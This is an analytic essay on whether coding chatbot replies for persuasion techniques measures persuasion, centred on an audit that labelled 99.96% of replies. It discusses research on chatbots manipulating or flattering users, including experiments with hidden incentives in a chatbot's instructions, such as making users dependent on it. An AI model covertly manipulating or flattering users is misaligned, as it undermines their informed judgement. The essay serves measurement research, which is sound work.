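# Construct Validity of Persuasion Coding When Nearly Every AI Reply Is Flagged

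## What technique coding is and what it would take for it to be valid

Technique coding is a way to measure persuasion in text. Researchers list techniques, such as appeals to logic or fear, and an annotator marks which ones each piece of text contains. Researchers have used the method to study propaganda, memes and conversations about charity. They now also apply it to the replies of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to count how often those replies persuade, manipulate or flatter.

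*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) coded simulated everyday conversations in which nobody had told the models to persuade, and 99.96% of the replies received at least one label. Chatbots may be trying to sway people in almost everything they write, or the labels may be picking up ordinary explanation, which gives reasons and so uses one of the techniques on the list. The percentage fits both readings equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message is persuasive.

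### Coding one reply

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether bread keeps better in the fridge, and it replies, "No, it doesn't. Starch crystallises fastest just above freezing, so a loaf goes stale sooner in the fridge than on the counter. Most bakers freeze whatever they can't eat within two days. Smart of you to check."

To code the reply, a researcher first needs a coding scheme, which is a fixed list of technique labels with definitions. Poungpeth and colleagues used a list of 40 techniques that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, in a study of how to persuade chatbots to break their safety rules. Under that list, the first sentence of the reply would get no label. The second would plausibly count as "logical appeal", the third as "social proof" (pointing to what other people do) and the last as "complimenting".

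The researcher also has to choose the unit of coding. If the unit is the sentence, three quarters of the sentences in this reply contain a technique. If it is the turn (one whole reply), as it was in the audit, the entire reply counts as containing one. If it is the conversation, a single labelled reply among ten is enough to mark the whole exchange as persuasive.

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so large studies mostly rely on an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label text in a person's place. For the audit, two expert annotators coded 53 replies and discussed their disagreements, and the team used the result to choose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from three candidate judges. Its instructions were to name up to three prominent techniques per turn, quote an example of each and add a brief justification. It could also return no techniques.

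Those instructions include three worked examples, each containing at least one technique, so the judge has no example of a reply that should receive no label. One example explains how nicotine patches and gum wean the body off nicotine. It is labeled "logical appeal" on the ground that the speaker explains their thinking step by step. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on computational persuasion, reproduces a different example of the same label from Zeng's list. That one describes the harms of smoking and then urges the reader to quit: "Make a logical choice for a longer, healthier life." The audit's example has only the explanation, without the urging. A judge that labels the sentence about starch is therefore doing what its instructions imply.

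The last step is to summarize the labels. Researchers can report how often each technique appears, but the headline figure is usually the any-technique rate, the share of replies with at least one label. This rate is saturated when it is so close to 100% that having a label no longer distinguishes one reply from another.

A different list can give a completely different figure for the same text. Bozdag and colleagues describe schemes with 8, 10, 22 and 40 categories, some of them tied to a single setting (one includes "Donation Information"), and conclude that the field has no unified framework. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, had an LLM judge look for only eight cues:

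- guilt-tripping
- stirring up fear
- casting other people as outsiders or running them down
- making people distrust their surroundings
- making people distrust their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They too report the share of replies with at least one cue. The bread reply would almost certainly score zero, unless a very strict annotator read the remark about bakers as pressure to conform.

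Some schemes narrow a label further by requiring more than certain wording in the reply. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour with 15 strategies, labels a reply "fabrication" only if the model lacks solid evidence in its written-out reasoning and still presents specific false data to the user, so a statistic alone is not enough. To apply such a rule, the annotator needs access to the reasoning and needs to know which claims are false.

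### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication that they remain free to resist. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses a similar definition. Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's reasoning or exploits its weak points, often without the person noticing. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

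Researchers dispute the first two. A widely used definition of persuasion by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which Bozdag and colleagues quote, covers only *successful* and *intentional* efforts. Under this definition, nobody can establish persuasion from the text alone, because the text doesn't show whether the effort succeeded. Applying the definition to LLMs is also a problem because it is controversial whether they have intentions at all, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. The audit defines "spontaneous persuasion" as the use of persuasive strategies where persuasion is not necessarily warranted, and its coding requires no evidence of intention or effect. This makes spontaneous persuasion much easier to count, but it also moves the concept some way from O'Keefe's definition.

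Manipulation is hard to separate from other kinds of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as the harmful part of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person room to reflect on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar contrast but adds that researchers disagree about how to apply it. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is always a clear boundary, and give the selective use of facts as a hard case. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) instead uses the result, treating a significant shift in opinion as the sign of successful persuasion and manipulation. That definition might also cover good teaching that changes a student's mind.

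Sycophancy also has competing definitions, though some are unusually precise. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions that must all hold: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the reply gets worse by some standard such as accuracy. A scheme that counts compliments would flag "Smart of you to check", but this definition would not, because the user had voiced no view to defer to and the answer is still correct.

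### Construct validity

Persuasiveness, like intelligence, is a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly as they can height. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, and AI researchers have taken it up in earnest only recently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standardised tests) for LLMs. Most of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

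To help locate failures in measurement, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition that ties it to things people can observe, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. In the audit, the broad concept is persuasion, the definition is in effect "contains at least one of these 40 techniques", the instrument is the judge with its instructions, and the measurement is 99.96%. That measurement could mislead because the judge misapplies the list, which a better judge would fix. A better judge would not help if the list itself includes things that are not persuasion.

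Whether a measurement is valid also depends on the claim it is used to support. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes several philosophical accounts of construct validity, including one that goes back to Samuel Messick and concerns the evidence and assumptions linking a measurement to its interpretation and use. On this view, the audit's percentage might be good support for "chatbot replies are full of reasons and encouragement" but poor support for "chatbots are constantly influencing their users".

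Validity is different from reliability, which is how far repeated or independent measurements give the same result. A scheme could label a reply as persuasive whenever it contains the word "because". Any two annotators would agree on every reply, and would agree again a month later, so the scheme would be perfectly reliable. But it would measure only whether a reply contains that word, not whether it is persuasive.

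Low reliability does limit validity, however, because random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them. Under the standard correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904 and Dementaviciute and colleagues use, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, that maximum is √0.4, or about 0.63, even if both measures track exactly the same concept. So it makes sense to check reliability early, but high reliability doesn't prove validity.

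### Four tests and what would count

*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure stays low for things that are not the concept. Technique coding most obviously needs to exclude ordinary explanation. To test this, a researcher could code texts that inform without advocating anything, such as encyclopedia entries or answers about why bread goes stale. Finding few labels on these texts and many on advertisements and campaign speeches would support the method, while finding similar rates on both would be strong evidence against it.

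*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a measure can fail this way unnoticed. It compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One score, BBQ-accuracy, is supposed to reflect social bias. A typical item describes John and Maria going to the gym together, asks who is strong, and expects the answer that the text does not say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and rankings on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A persuasion score could similarly be tracking explanation.

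Discriminant evidence also has to be precise. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found no clear link between some safety scores and task success. Its intervals were too wide to rule out a meaningful link, so it did not treat the null result as evidence of discriminant validity. A handful of encyclopedia entries would also be too few to establish discriminant validity.

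*Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same concept agree. The coding would be supported if independent readers also found the replies with the most technique labels the pushiest, and finding no relationship would count against it. But measures can also agree because they share a method, which makes agreement weaker evidence. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that sharing an LLM judge strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53), while sharing a concept did not (−0.06). Two coding schemes that use LLM judges might therefore agree because the judges have the same tendencies. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that methods can agree without any of them measuring persuasion, but if they reliably disagree, at least one of them must be measuring something else.

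Saturation is a problem here too. In the audit, only three of 7,657 replies went without a label, and a score that is the same for nearly every reply has almost no variation to correlate with other measures. Desai and colleagues faced a related problem and dropped four benchmarks from their analysis because the best model on each barely outscored the median one. For technique coding, a researcher would have to use finer statistics, such as the number of labels per reply or the mix of techniques.

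A *known-groups test* checks whether a measure separates texts that researchers already know to differ. For persuasion coding, the natural comparison is between replies written with and without an instruction to persuade. Clearly higher scores for the instructed replies would support the coding, and matching scores would count against it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind for sycophancy. In one study, 291 people read conversations with chatbots instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. The flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 on a five-point scale and the challenging ones 2.70. The paper calls this discriminant validity. That usage is common but confusing, because telling a flatterer from a critic does not show that the scale can tell a flatterer from someone who is merely warm, or who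 agrees because the user is right. Similarly, a persuasion coding scheme could separate instructed replies from ordinary ones and still label every explanation as persuasion.

*Criterion validity* is evidence that a measure predicts the outcome that matters, which for persuasion is a change in belief or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues measured both outcomes in a study of 10,101 participants. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked to a model or read static information cards, then rated the belief again and chose whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment. The study measures propensity (how often the model uses manipulative cues) separately from efficacy (how far people's beliefs or behaviour change). Finding that replies with more techniques reliably change beliefs or behaviour more than replies with fewer would support technique coding,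 while finding no such relationship would count against reading the labels as a measure of influence. Akbulut and colleagues report that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

Even if technique labels predicted belief change, that would not fully settle whether they identify persuasion, because explanations often change beliefs too. Someone who reads an explanation that bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and believes it, has changed their mind. A scheme that mistook explanations for persuasion could therefore still predict belief change quite well. If the labels did not predict belief change, the result would be ambiguous for manipulation in particular. Under the definition Akbulut and colleagues use, an attempt to get around someone's reasoning is a harm in itself even when it fails, so a label could correctly identify such attempts without predicting any change of mind.

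## Conceptual arguments on whether explanation can be told apart from persuasion

Philosophers and communication scholars have tried to distinguish explanation from persuasion by the speaker's intentions, the hearer's response and the message itself. Annotators coding chatbot replies usually see only the message.

### Intent, effect and form

Intent is the most common criterion. Worthington, in *What is Persuasion?*, a textbook chapter based on Daniel O'Keefe's work, points out that "I persuaded Casey" implies intent, so a speaker who didn't mean to has to add "accidentally". McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adds that a persuader wants to move a particular attitude in a particular direction, and succeeds only if it moves that way. A doctor who describes surgery and physiotherapy without preferring either may change the patient's mind without persuading them,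 while a doctor who hopes the patient will choose surgery would be persuading even if they used the same words.

As Worthington explains, O'Keefe offers these features as what the clearest cases of persuasion have in common, not as a strict definition, and other cases are borderline. For example, if I lend my roommate a textbook because she has threatened to evict me, it's debatable whether she persuaded me.

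Gass and Seiter (2004), in *Embracing Divergence*, also distinguish pure cases of persuasion from borderline ones, which may explain why other writers cite them for quite different definitions. LibreTexts' *Persuasion Defined* quotes a very wide one, covering the creation, reinforcement, modification or extinction of beliefs without mentioning intent. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites them for the view that persuasion is intentional, non-coercive and symbolic. The two definitions are compatible if the narrow one describes pure persuasion and the wide one also includes borderline cases. A chatbot reply that nobody meant to be persuasive would then be borderline at best, and the audit's 99.96% would combine borderline cases with any pure ones.

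With LLMs, researchers can partly get around the question of intent by telling the model to persuade. Poungpeth and colleagues did this in a comparison condition, where they told the models to answer as persuasively as possible. But someone who reads only the reply doesn't see the instructions, which contain the evidence of intent. Without such instructions, it is unclear whose intention would count. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises this as an ethical problem about how to judge a case where a system misleads someone and no identifiable human intention accounts for it.

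An effect criterion avoids that puzzle because it depends only on whether the hearer's mind changed, which researchers can measure. Used alone, though, it misclassifies some obvious cases. It would count a physics lecture that corrects a common mistake as persuasion and exclude a campaign speech that converts nobody. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues avoid both errors by combining the criteria. Their survey of work published up to October 2025 defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction, and includes only studies that report how people responded. It explicitly excludes papers that measure persuasion through properties of the text alone. A study designed like the audit would not qualify because its users were simulated.

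Technique coding relies on form, counting a reply as persuasion if it contains a listed technique. This is by far the easiest criterion to apply because it requires neither a theory of machine intentions nor human participants. Whether it identifies persuasion depends on how well form tracks intent and effect.

### The case for calling explanation persuasion

The broad view that explanation is a kind of persuasion has some support. Explanations change beliefs, and experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review suggest that facts are a large part of what makes chatbots persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 study by Valdemar Danry and colleagues as finding that adversarial explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones.

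Explaining also involves choosing what to include and what to put first. Someone who explains a medicine has to decide whether to begin with the benefits or the side effects, and it's not clear that any order is neutral. McKenna describes a historian who claims to be setting out plain facts but picks only those that flatter a favourite figure. Every sentence in such an account may be true and neutral in style.

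Poungpeth and colleagues open with their own example, in which a student with depression asks a chatbot for help with unfinished assignments. The reply includes two figures, that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, and then suggests asking about the school's mental health accommodations. They call the first figure social proof and the second evidence-based persuasion. This is a reasonable reading, since the figures may well make the student more willing to ask for help, and the reply ends with a recommendation. It's less clear what the figures would be persuading the student of without that recommendation.

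The most general version of the broad view comes from the study of rhetoric. Schiappa (2001), in *Second Thoughts on the Critiques of Big Rhetoric*, uses "Big Rhetoric" for the position that virtually everything can be described as rhetorical. One argument for this position is that all persuasive action is rhetorical and all use of language is persuasive, so all use of language is rhetorical. Richard Weaver supported the second premise, holding that whenever we describe or label something, we are preaching a way of making sense of it. Kenneth Burke likewise wrote that wherever there is meaning, there is persuasion.

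A common reply is that a concept covering all speech explains nothing, because it no longer distinguishes one piece of speech from another. Some scholars of rhetoric do want a narrower definition. Fuller (2003), in *The Globalization of Rhetoric and Its Discontents*, argues against turning the word "rhetoric" into "an academic free-trade zone". Schiappa reviews the main criticisms of the broad definition and rejects them for lack of evidence.

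The objection that a concept covering all language explains nothing seems too quick. Every object in a kitchen has mass, but mass is still a useful concept there because a cook needs to know how much flour to use. Persuasion could likewise be present in all language but in different amounts. But a defender of the broad view can't treat the 99.96% any-technique rate as a discovery. If all language persuades, the true figure is 100% for chatbots, encyclopedias and weather reports alike, and researchers could have known that without coding any replies. To discover something, they would need to measure how much a reply persuades, or in what way, and the any-technique rate measures neither.

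Under Schiappa's definition, someone *can* also describe a reply as rhetorical, but this is a fairly weak claim. It doesn't imply that the reply is pushing the reader toward anything, and the audit's figure sounds alarming because it suggests such pushing.

### Explanation and argument

Argumentation theory has a narrower distinction that looks more promising. In an explanation, a speaker tells a listener why something is so when both already accept that it is, whereas in an argument the speaker gives reasons to believe something that is in doubt. "The road is wet because it rained" and "It must have rained, because the road is wet" contain the same two facts and the word "because", but the first is normally an explanation, since anyone can see that the road is wet, and the second is normally an argument.

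On this view, whether something is an explanation depends partly on the conversation around it. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, describes an explanation as a product that addresses an explanatory question, such as a request for a reason or a contrast. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes a similar idea from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who holds that explanation, unlike causal attribution, requires an exchange between parties. Arguments also depend on their audience. *Persuasion*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, quotes Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who define argumentation by its aim to "induce or increase the mind's adherence" to a thesis.

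To apply this to technique coding, suppose a chatbot writes this about a statin, a common heart medicine: "It blocks an enzyme that your liver uses to make cholesterol. With less cholesterol in the blood, less of it builds up in your artery walls. That's why people who take it have fewer heart attacks."

Ana has taken the medicine for a year, knows that it prevents heart attacks and has asked how. The reply explains something she already accepts. Ben has refused the medicine because he thinks it does nothing, and has told the chatbot so. The account of the enzyme gives him a reason to believe that the medicine prevents heart attacks, which he doubts. The chatbot is arguing with Ben, and if he changes his mind and takes the medicine, most people would say that the chatbot persuaded him.

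The words are identical, so anyone who labels the reply alone must give it the same label in both cases. "Logical appeal" is right for Ben but wrong for Ana if the label is supposed to indicate persuasion, and "no technique" is right only for Ana. Given 100 such pairs, an annotator who applied any fixed rule to the replies alone would label exactly 100 of the 200 cases correctly. Neither more training nor a more capable judge would improve that result.

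Showing the annotator the user's messages removes this obstacle, since they include Ben's refusal. But this helps only if the label's definition refers to what the user doubted. Under the audit's instructions, step-by-step explanation counts as "logical appeal", and both patients get a step-by-step explanation. A judge could read the whole conversation, understand that Ana has no doubts, and still be right to apply the label under those instructions.

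The distinction between argument and explanation also has limits, because many questions people ask chatbots are like neither Ana's nor Ben's. Someone who asks *whether* bread keeps better in the fridge has no settled view, so a reply that says no and gives a reason is, strictly speaking, an argument. Someone who asks *why* bread goes stale faster in the fridge gets an explanation. Yet few people would say that only the first person had been the target of persuasion, since both wanted to know something and got an answer. A scheme that replaced "contains a technique" with "contains an argument" would therefore exclude some ordinary explanations but still flag many ordinary answers.

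A single reply can also both explain and persuade. A doctor may explain Ana's medicine to her because she may be more likely to keep taking it once she understands it. It might be more realistic to ask annotators what the reply is meant to get the user to accept, and whether the user had resisted it or left the question open. Annotators would then at least have to name the direction that McKenna considers part of persuasion, though for many replies they might have to write "nothing in particular".

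### Manipulation and what a transcript can show

The main philosophical accounts define manipulation by things that are mostly outside the text, so it can be hard to spot from the text alone. However, some of the eight cues that Google DeepMind's judge looked for, such as false urgency, are more specific than "logical appeal".

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) builds on this account. It distinguishes manipulation, which involves covertly pursuing an objective that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect, from persuasion, which means openly arguing for a position that the user can judge on its merits. In the paper's experiment, people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conditions the chatbot's instructions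 contained a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers knew which conversations had a hidden incentive because they had written the instructions.

Without that knowledge, an annotator may have little to go on. Suppose a statin manufacturer secretly pays for Ben's chatbot to recommend its product. The three sentences about the enzyme could remain unchanged and true, but the conversation would now contain hidden influence. *CogManip* has a similar difficulty with some of its categories. Its definition of manipulation requires covert influence towards goals the manipulator already has, and one of its three groups of strategies includes apparent concessions that lower the user's guard, which can look the same as sincere concessions in a transcript.

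Robert Noggle's account focuses on the hearer. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, manipulation induces a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. A transcript is more useful for applying this account. If the chatbot tells Ben that he will be dead within a week without the tablets, an annotator who knows some medicine can see that the claim is false and that any panic it causes would be out of proportion. The transcript won't show whether Ben panicked. It also won't help much with true statements that frighten some people far more than the facts warrant, because their effect depends on the reader.

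Michael Klenk has argued that manipulation is marked by carelessness and needn't be hidden. A manipulator picks a way of influencing someone because it works, without caring whether it helps them see good reasons. This account suits AI systems rather well because it doesn't require a secret plan. If a company tuned a chatbot on whatever kept patients taking their tablets, the chatbot might describe the enzyme because patients who heard about enzymes tended to comply. The explanation would be true and Ben might learn something from it, but nobody would have chosen it for that reason. A researcher couldn't tell this from a single reply. They would have to know how the company trained the system, or collect many replies and see whether the chatbot keeps giving the same reasons in cases where they are false.

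An annotator can often check a transcript for falsehoods and pressure, which gives partial evidence of manipulation in Noggle's sense. Judging hiddenness or carelessness usually requires evidence about the model's instructions or training.

The same goes for rational persuasion, the benign counterpart. McKenna quotes a definition by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas with four conditions: the speaker brings about the hearer's new attitude, the speaker does so only by giving reasons, the hearer adopts the attitude because they recognise those reasons, and the speaker intends all of this. Only the second condition is even partly visible in the text, and McKenna doubts that even this one is easy to apply. A film that shows factory farming with hardly any narration never states a moral reason, yet it surely gives viewers reasons. The biased historian states only facts but is still manipulative.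 A high rate of "logical appeal" therefore doesn't prove that chatbots are persuading people rationally, or that they are persuading people at all.

### Defining message features without their effects

If form is such a poor guide, it may be tempting to define techniques by what they do to people. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues that researchers should do the opposite. (A "manipulation check" here is an experimenter's check that two versions of a message really differ, and has nothing to do with manipulative speech.)

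O'Keefe criticizes, among other work, experiments on fear appeals in which researchers defined a strong appeal as one that frightened people more than a weak one did. If strong appeals then persuaded more people, the researchers had learned that frightened readers are easier to persuade, but someone designing a message still wouldn't know what to write to frighten them.

He finds the same problem in research on argument quality. The elaboration likelihood model, a leading theory of persuasion, defines a strong argument as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when researchers tell people to think about it. To find strong arguments, researchers have one group rate a pool of arguments, then give the highest- and lowest-rated ones to a second group and record their thoughts. This identifies which arguments people respond to well, but not what those arguments have in common.

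O'Keefe wants researchers to use intrinsic features instead, such as whether a message begins with a metaphor, states its conclusion or names its sources. Length is the simplest example, because a word count can be correct even if readers don't notice that one message is longer than another. Once a feature is defined independently of its effects, researchers can ask separately whether it changes some state of mind, such as fear, and whether that state changes beliefs or behaviour.

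Researchers often skip the last step, which is to test whether people's perceptions are related to the outcome. O'Keefe looked at reviews of research on how people decide to protect themselves from threats. In one review, between 24 and 33 cases, depending on the perception, tested whether messages changed people's perceptions of the threat or of what they could do about it. In another, only 10 to 25 cases related those perceptions to the outcome, even though researchers commonly had the data to do so.

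The best defence of technique coding, at least in principle, is that it identifies techniques without assuming they persuade. Researchers can label replies that contain a statistic, then test whether statistics change minds. If a statistic received the label only when it changed someone's mind, the claim that labelled statistics change minds would be true by definition.

However, defining a feature this way doesn't justify calling it "persuasive". "Contains a statistic" describes the text, while "evidence-based persuasion", the audit's term for much the same thing, suggests an aim or an effect. The presence of a statistic is not evidence of either. O'Keefe's advice supports counting the feature, but the name needs separate justification.

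Features and responses also don't separate as neatly as the word count suggests, as O'Keefe concedes at the end of his article. He says that a message's meaning, for example, doesn't fall cleanly on one side, and he compares his distinction to a ladder that one throws away after climbing it. Many technique labels have this problem. To decide whether "most bakers freeze whatever they can't eat" is social proof or a storage tip, an annotator has to imagine how someone would take it, and two sensible annotators may imagine different people.

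Designers of coding schemes therefore face a trade-off. A definition based more closely on a reply's wording is easier to apply, but it also counts more ordinary explanation as persuasion. Adding conditions about purpose, doubt or effect makes the label match persuasion more closely, but annotators then need information that the reply doesn't contain.

### The test in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers faced a version of this problem and chose to require several conditions at once. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, bans, among other things, AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if they meet further conditions. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also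 lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again with conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, the ban applies only when all of these conditions are met, and lawful persuasion falls outside it. If the true account of the enzyme convinces Ben, he makes a decision he would not otherwise have made, but he is better informed and the ban doesn't apply. If a chatbot frightens him off the medicine with an invented study and he has a heart attack, several of the conditions are plausibly met. A technique count could at most help establish the first condition, and "logical appeal" wouldn't help even there,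 because giving reasons is neither subliminal nor deceptive in itself.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They say their own evaluation can't simply copy this definition because ethics rules prevent experimenters from causing participants significant harm, so they measure milder outcomes. They also count manipulative cues, partly because a model's behaviour is what evaluators can reliably observe before its release. If the cues turned out to predict the outcomes well, counting them could give a warning before anyone came to harm.

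## Audits of conversations and how often they find persuasion

Some audits find persuasion in almost every chatbot reply, while others find seriously worrying behavior in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Both figures could be right because the auditors counted very different things.

### The audit behind the 99.96% figure

Poungpeth and colleagues rewrote 40 popular Reddit posts as one-sentence questions. Ten posts came from each of four forums, which cover simple explanations, mental health, marketing and politics. One question was why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Another was whether Jared Kushner abandoned a national COVID-19 testing plan for political advantage.

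A language model then played the user. It replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, and ended the conversation once it judged that the user had the information they wanted. The chatbot was one of five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions (one plain, one with a request to persuade) produced 6,000 conversations.

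The plain instructions told each model to generate the next response that "AI would make", so the models were writing lines for a character called AI. This may have brought out stock chatbot habits. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to conversations with real users.

The judge left only three replies unlabelled and used 35 of the 40 labels. "Logical appeal" was the most common, at 68.9% of replies, followed by "framing" (presenting something in a particular light) at 34.3%. The team also applied the list to 372 highly upvoted comments that people had written under the original posts. Only 63.4% of these contained a technique, and 22.6% contained "logical appeal". People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony than the chatbots did, and some made threats, which no chatbot did.

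More than a third of the human comments received no label, so the method doesn't flag everything. This is probably the best evidence in the audit that the labels pick up something distinctive about chatbots, but chatbots might just explain more.

Some of the audit's other results suggest the same thing. "Logical appeal" was more common in replies to questions from the forum for simple explanations (82.0%) than in replies about politics (75.9%), although one would expect more persuasion about politics. "Evidence-based persuasion" rose by 11.8 percentage points when the simulated user asked factual questions, presumably because the replies gave the facts requested. Overall, the density of techniques was about the same whether the user argued or asked a simple question. The reply to Ben, who doubted his medicine, would have received about as many labels as the reply to Ana, who only wanted to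 know how it worked.

Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that a user's conversational style has little influence on how models persuade. But the same pattern would appear if the labels mostly recorded how chatbots explain things. The comparison between forums is weak evidence by itself, because it uses ten questions per forum and developers may have trained their models to be careful about politics.

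### Judge error or the scheme itself

One possible reason for the saturation is that the LLM judge flags persuasion where there is none. Its instructions somewhat encourage this. They include no example of a reply without a technique, and all three worked examples come from conversations in which the chatbot is helping someone quit smoking. In one, the chatbot's reply begins, "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common," which is labeled "confirmation bias" because it affirms what the user thinks. A judge that followed this example closely could apply the same label to almost any reply that starts by agreeing.

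Still, the judge's mistakes probably aren't the main cause. Poungpeth and colleagues report an accuracy@3 of 98.1 and a precision@3 of 58.3 for the judge on the 53 replies that the two experts coded. By the usual definitions, this means that the judge gave each reply at most three labels, that at least one label matched an expert's in 98.1% of replies, and that 58.3% of the judge's labels matched.

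An accuracy of 98.1% on 53 replies means that the judge matched an expert label on 52 of them. A match requires an expert label, so the experts must also have found a technique in at least 52 of the 53 replies. Replacing the judge with these experts would therefore leave the any-technique rate at around 98%. The sample is small, but even allowing for chance, the experts' rate would probably be at least 90%.

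The team counted a technique as present if either expert had marked it, which may have raised the experts' rate somewhat compared with requiring both to agree. If each expert had labelled only 87% of the replies, and their omissions were unrelated, the two together would still have covered 98%.

The effect of a stricter rule depends on how often the experts disagreed. After they had discussed their disagreements, their agreement beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was .847 when the team pooled all the labels and .597 when it gave each technique equal weight. This suggests they agreed well on common techniques like "logical appeal" and less well on rare ones. A stricter rule might therefore remove many of the rare labels but leave most replies with a common one.

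The precision figure is more of a problem for the individual labels. About four in ten of the judge's labels matched neither expert's. A reply with one correct label and two wrong ones still counts as a success under accuracy@3, and correctly counts towards the any-technique rate. But errors on the "logical appeal" label directly affect the estimate that 68.9% of replies contain one.

The validation also can't show whether the judge correctly returns nothing when a reply contains no persuasion technique. Estimating its false positive rate would have required many replies in which the experts found no technique, and the sample contained at most one. In early trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash named fewer techniques than the experts and GPT-5 mini named more, so the team asked for up to three techniques per reply. Of the two scores the team then used, only precision@3 penalises surplus labels.

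Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies of all five audited models, including its own. This could distort a ranking of the models, but it can't explain why nearly all of the other four models' replies also received labels.

The team set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1 for the human comments and 0 for the chatbot replies, choosing whichever value worked best on each. Even so, accuracy@3 was only 73.3 on the comments. The judge may have missed techniques in some comments it left unlabelled, which would make the gap between people and chatbots smaller than it looks. Reply length may also account for part of the gap.

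Experts who code ordinary chatbot replies for the scheme's 40 techniques also find at least one in nearly every reply, so the scheme itself looks like the main reason the rate is so high.

### Instructed and ordinary replies

The audit also allows a known-groups test, because half of the conversations used instructions that gave the model the goal of convincing the user that its answer was correct.

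The any-technique rate can't pass this test. Only three ordinary replies lacked a label, so even if every instructed reply had one, the rates would differ by only 0.04 percentage points. That difference would be very weak evidence that the instruction had an effect, because if the groups were equally large and the instruction made no difference, all three unlabelled replies would still land in the ordinary group one time in eight.

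Individual labels do better. Suppose someone has equal numbers of instructed and ordinary replies and has to sort them using a single label. Guessing at random would put 50% of them in the right group. The rates in the audit imply the following results:

| Label | Ordinary replies | Instructed replies | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any technique | 99.96% | at most 100% | at most 50.02% |
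| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 54% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% | 59% |
| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 3.7% | 59% |

"Framing" was much more common when models had to persuade, as a persuasion label should be. "Logical appeal", the most common label in the audit, barely distinguishes the groups. "Reflective thinking" covers questions that get users to think through their own reasons. It separates the groups about as well as "framing" does, but in the wrong direction, because it was nearly six times as common when nobody had asked for persuasion. This makes sense, since a chatbot that has to convince users has less reason to ask what they think. But the any-technique rate still counts these questions as persuasion.

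Even these partial successes should be read with some caution. The judge could name only three techniques per reply, so a rise in "framing" may have pushed "reflective thinking" off some lists. The persuasive instructions, unlike the plain ones, also described the model as an expert at simplifying complex information, and some of the differences could come from that description.

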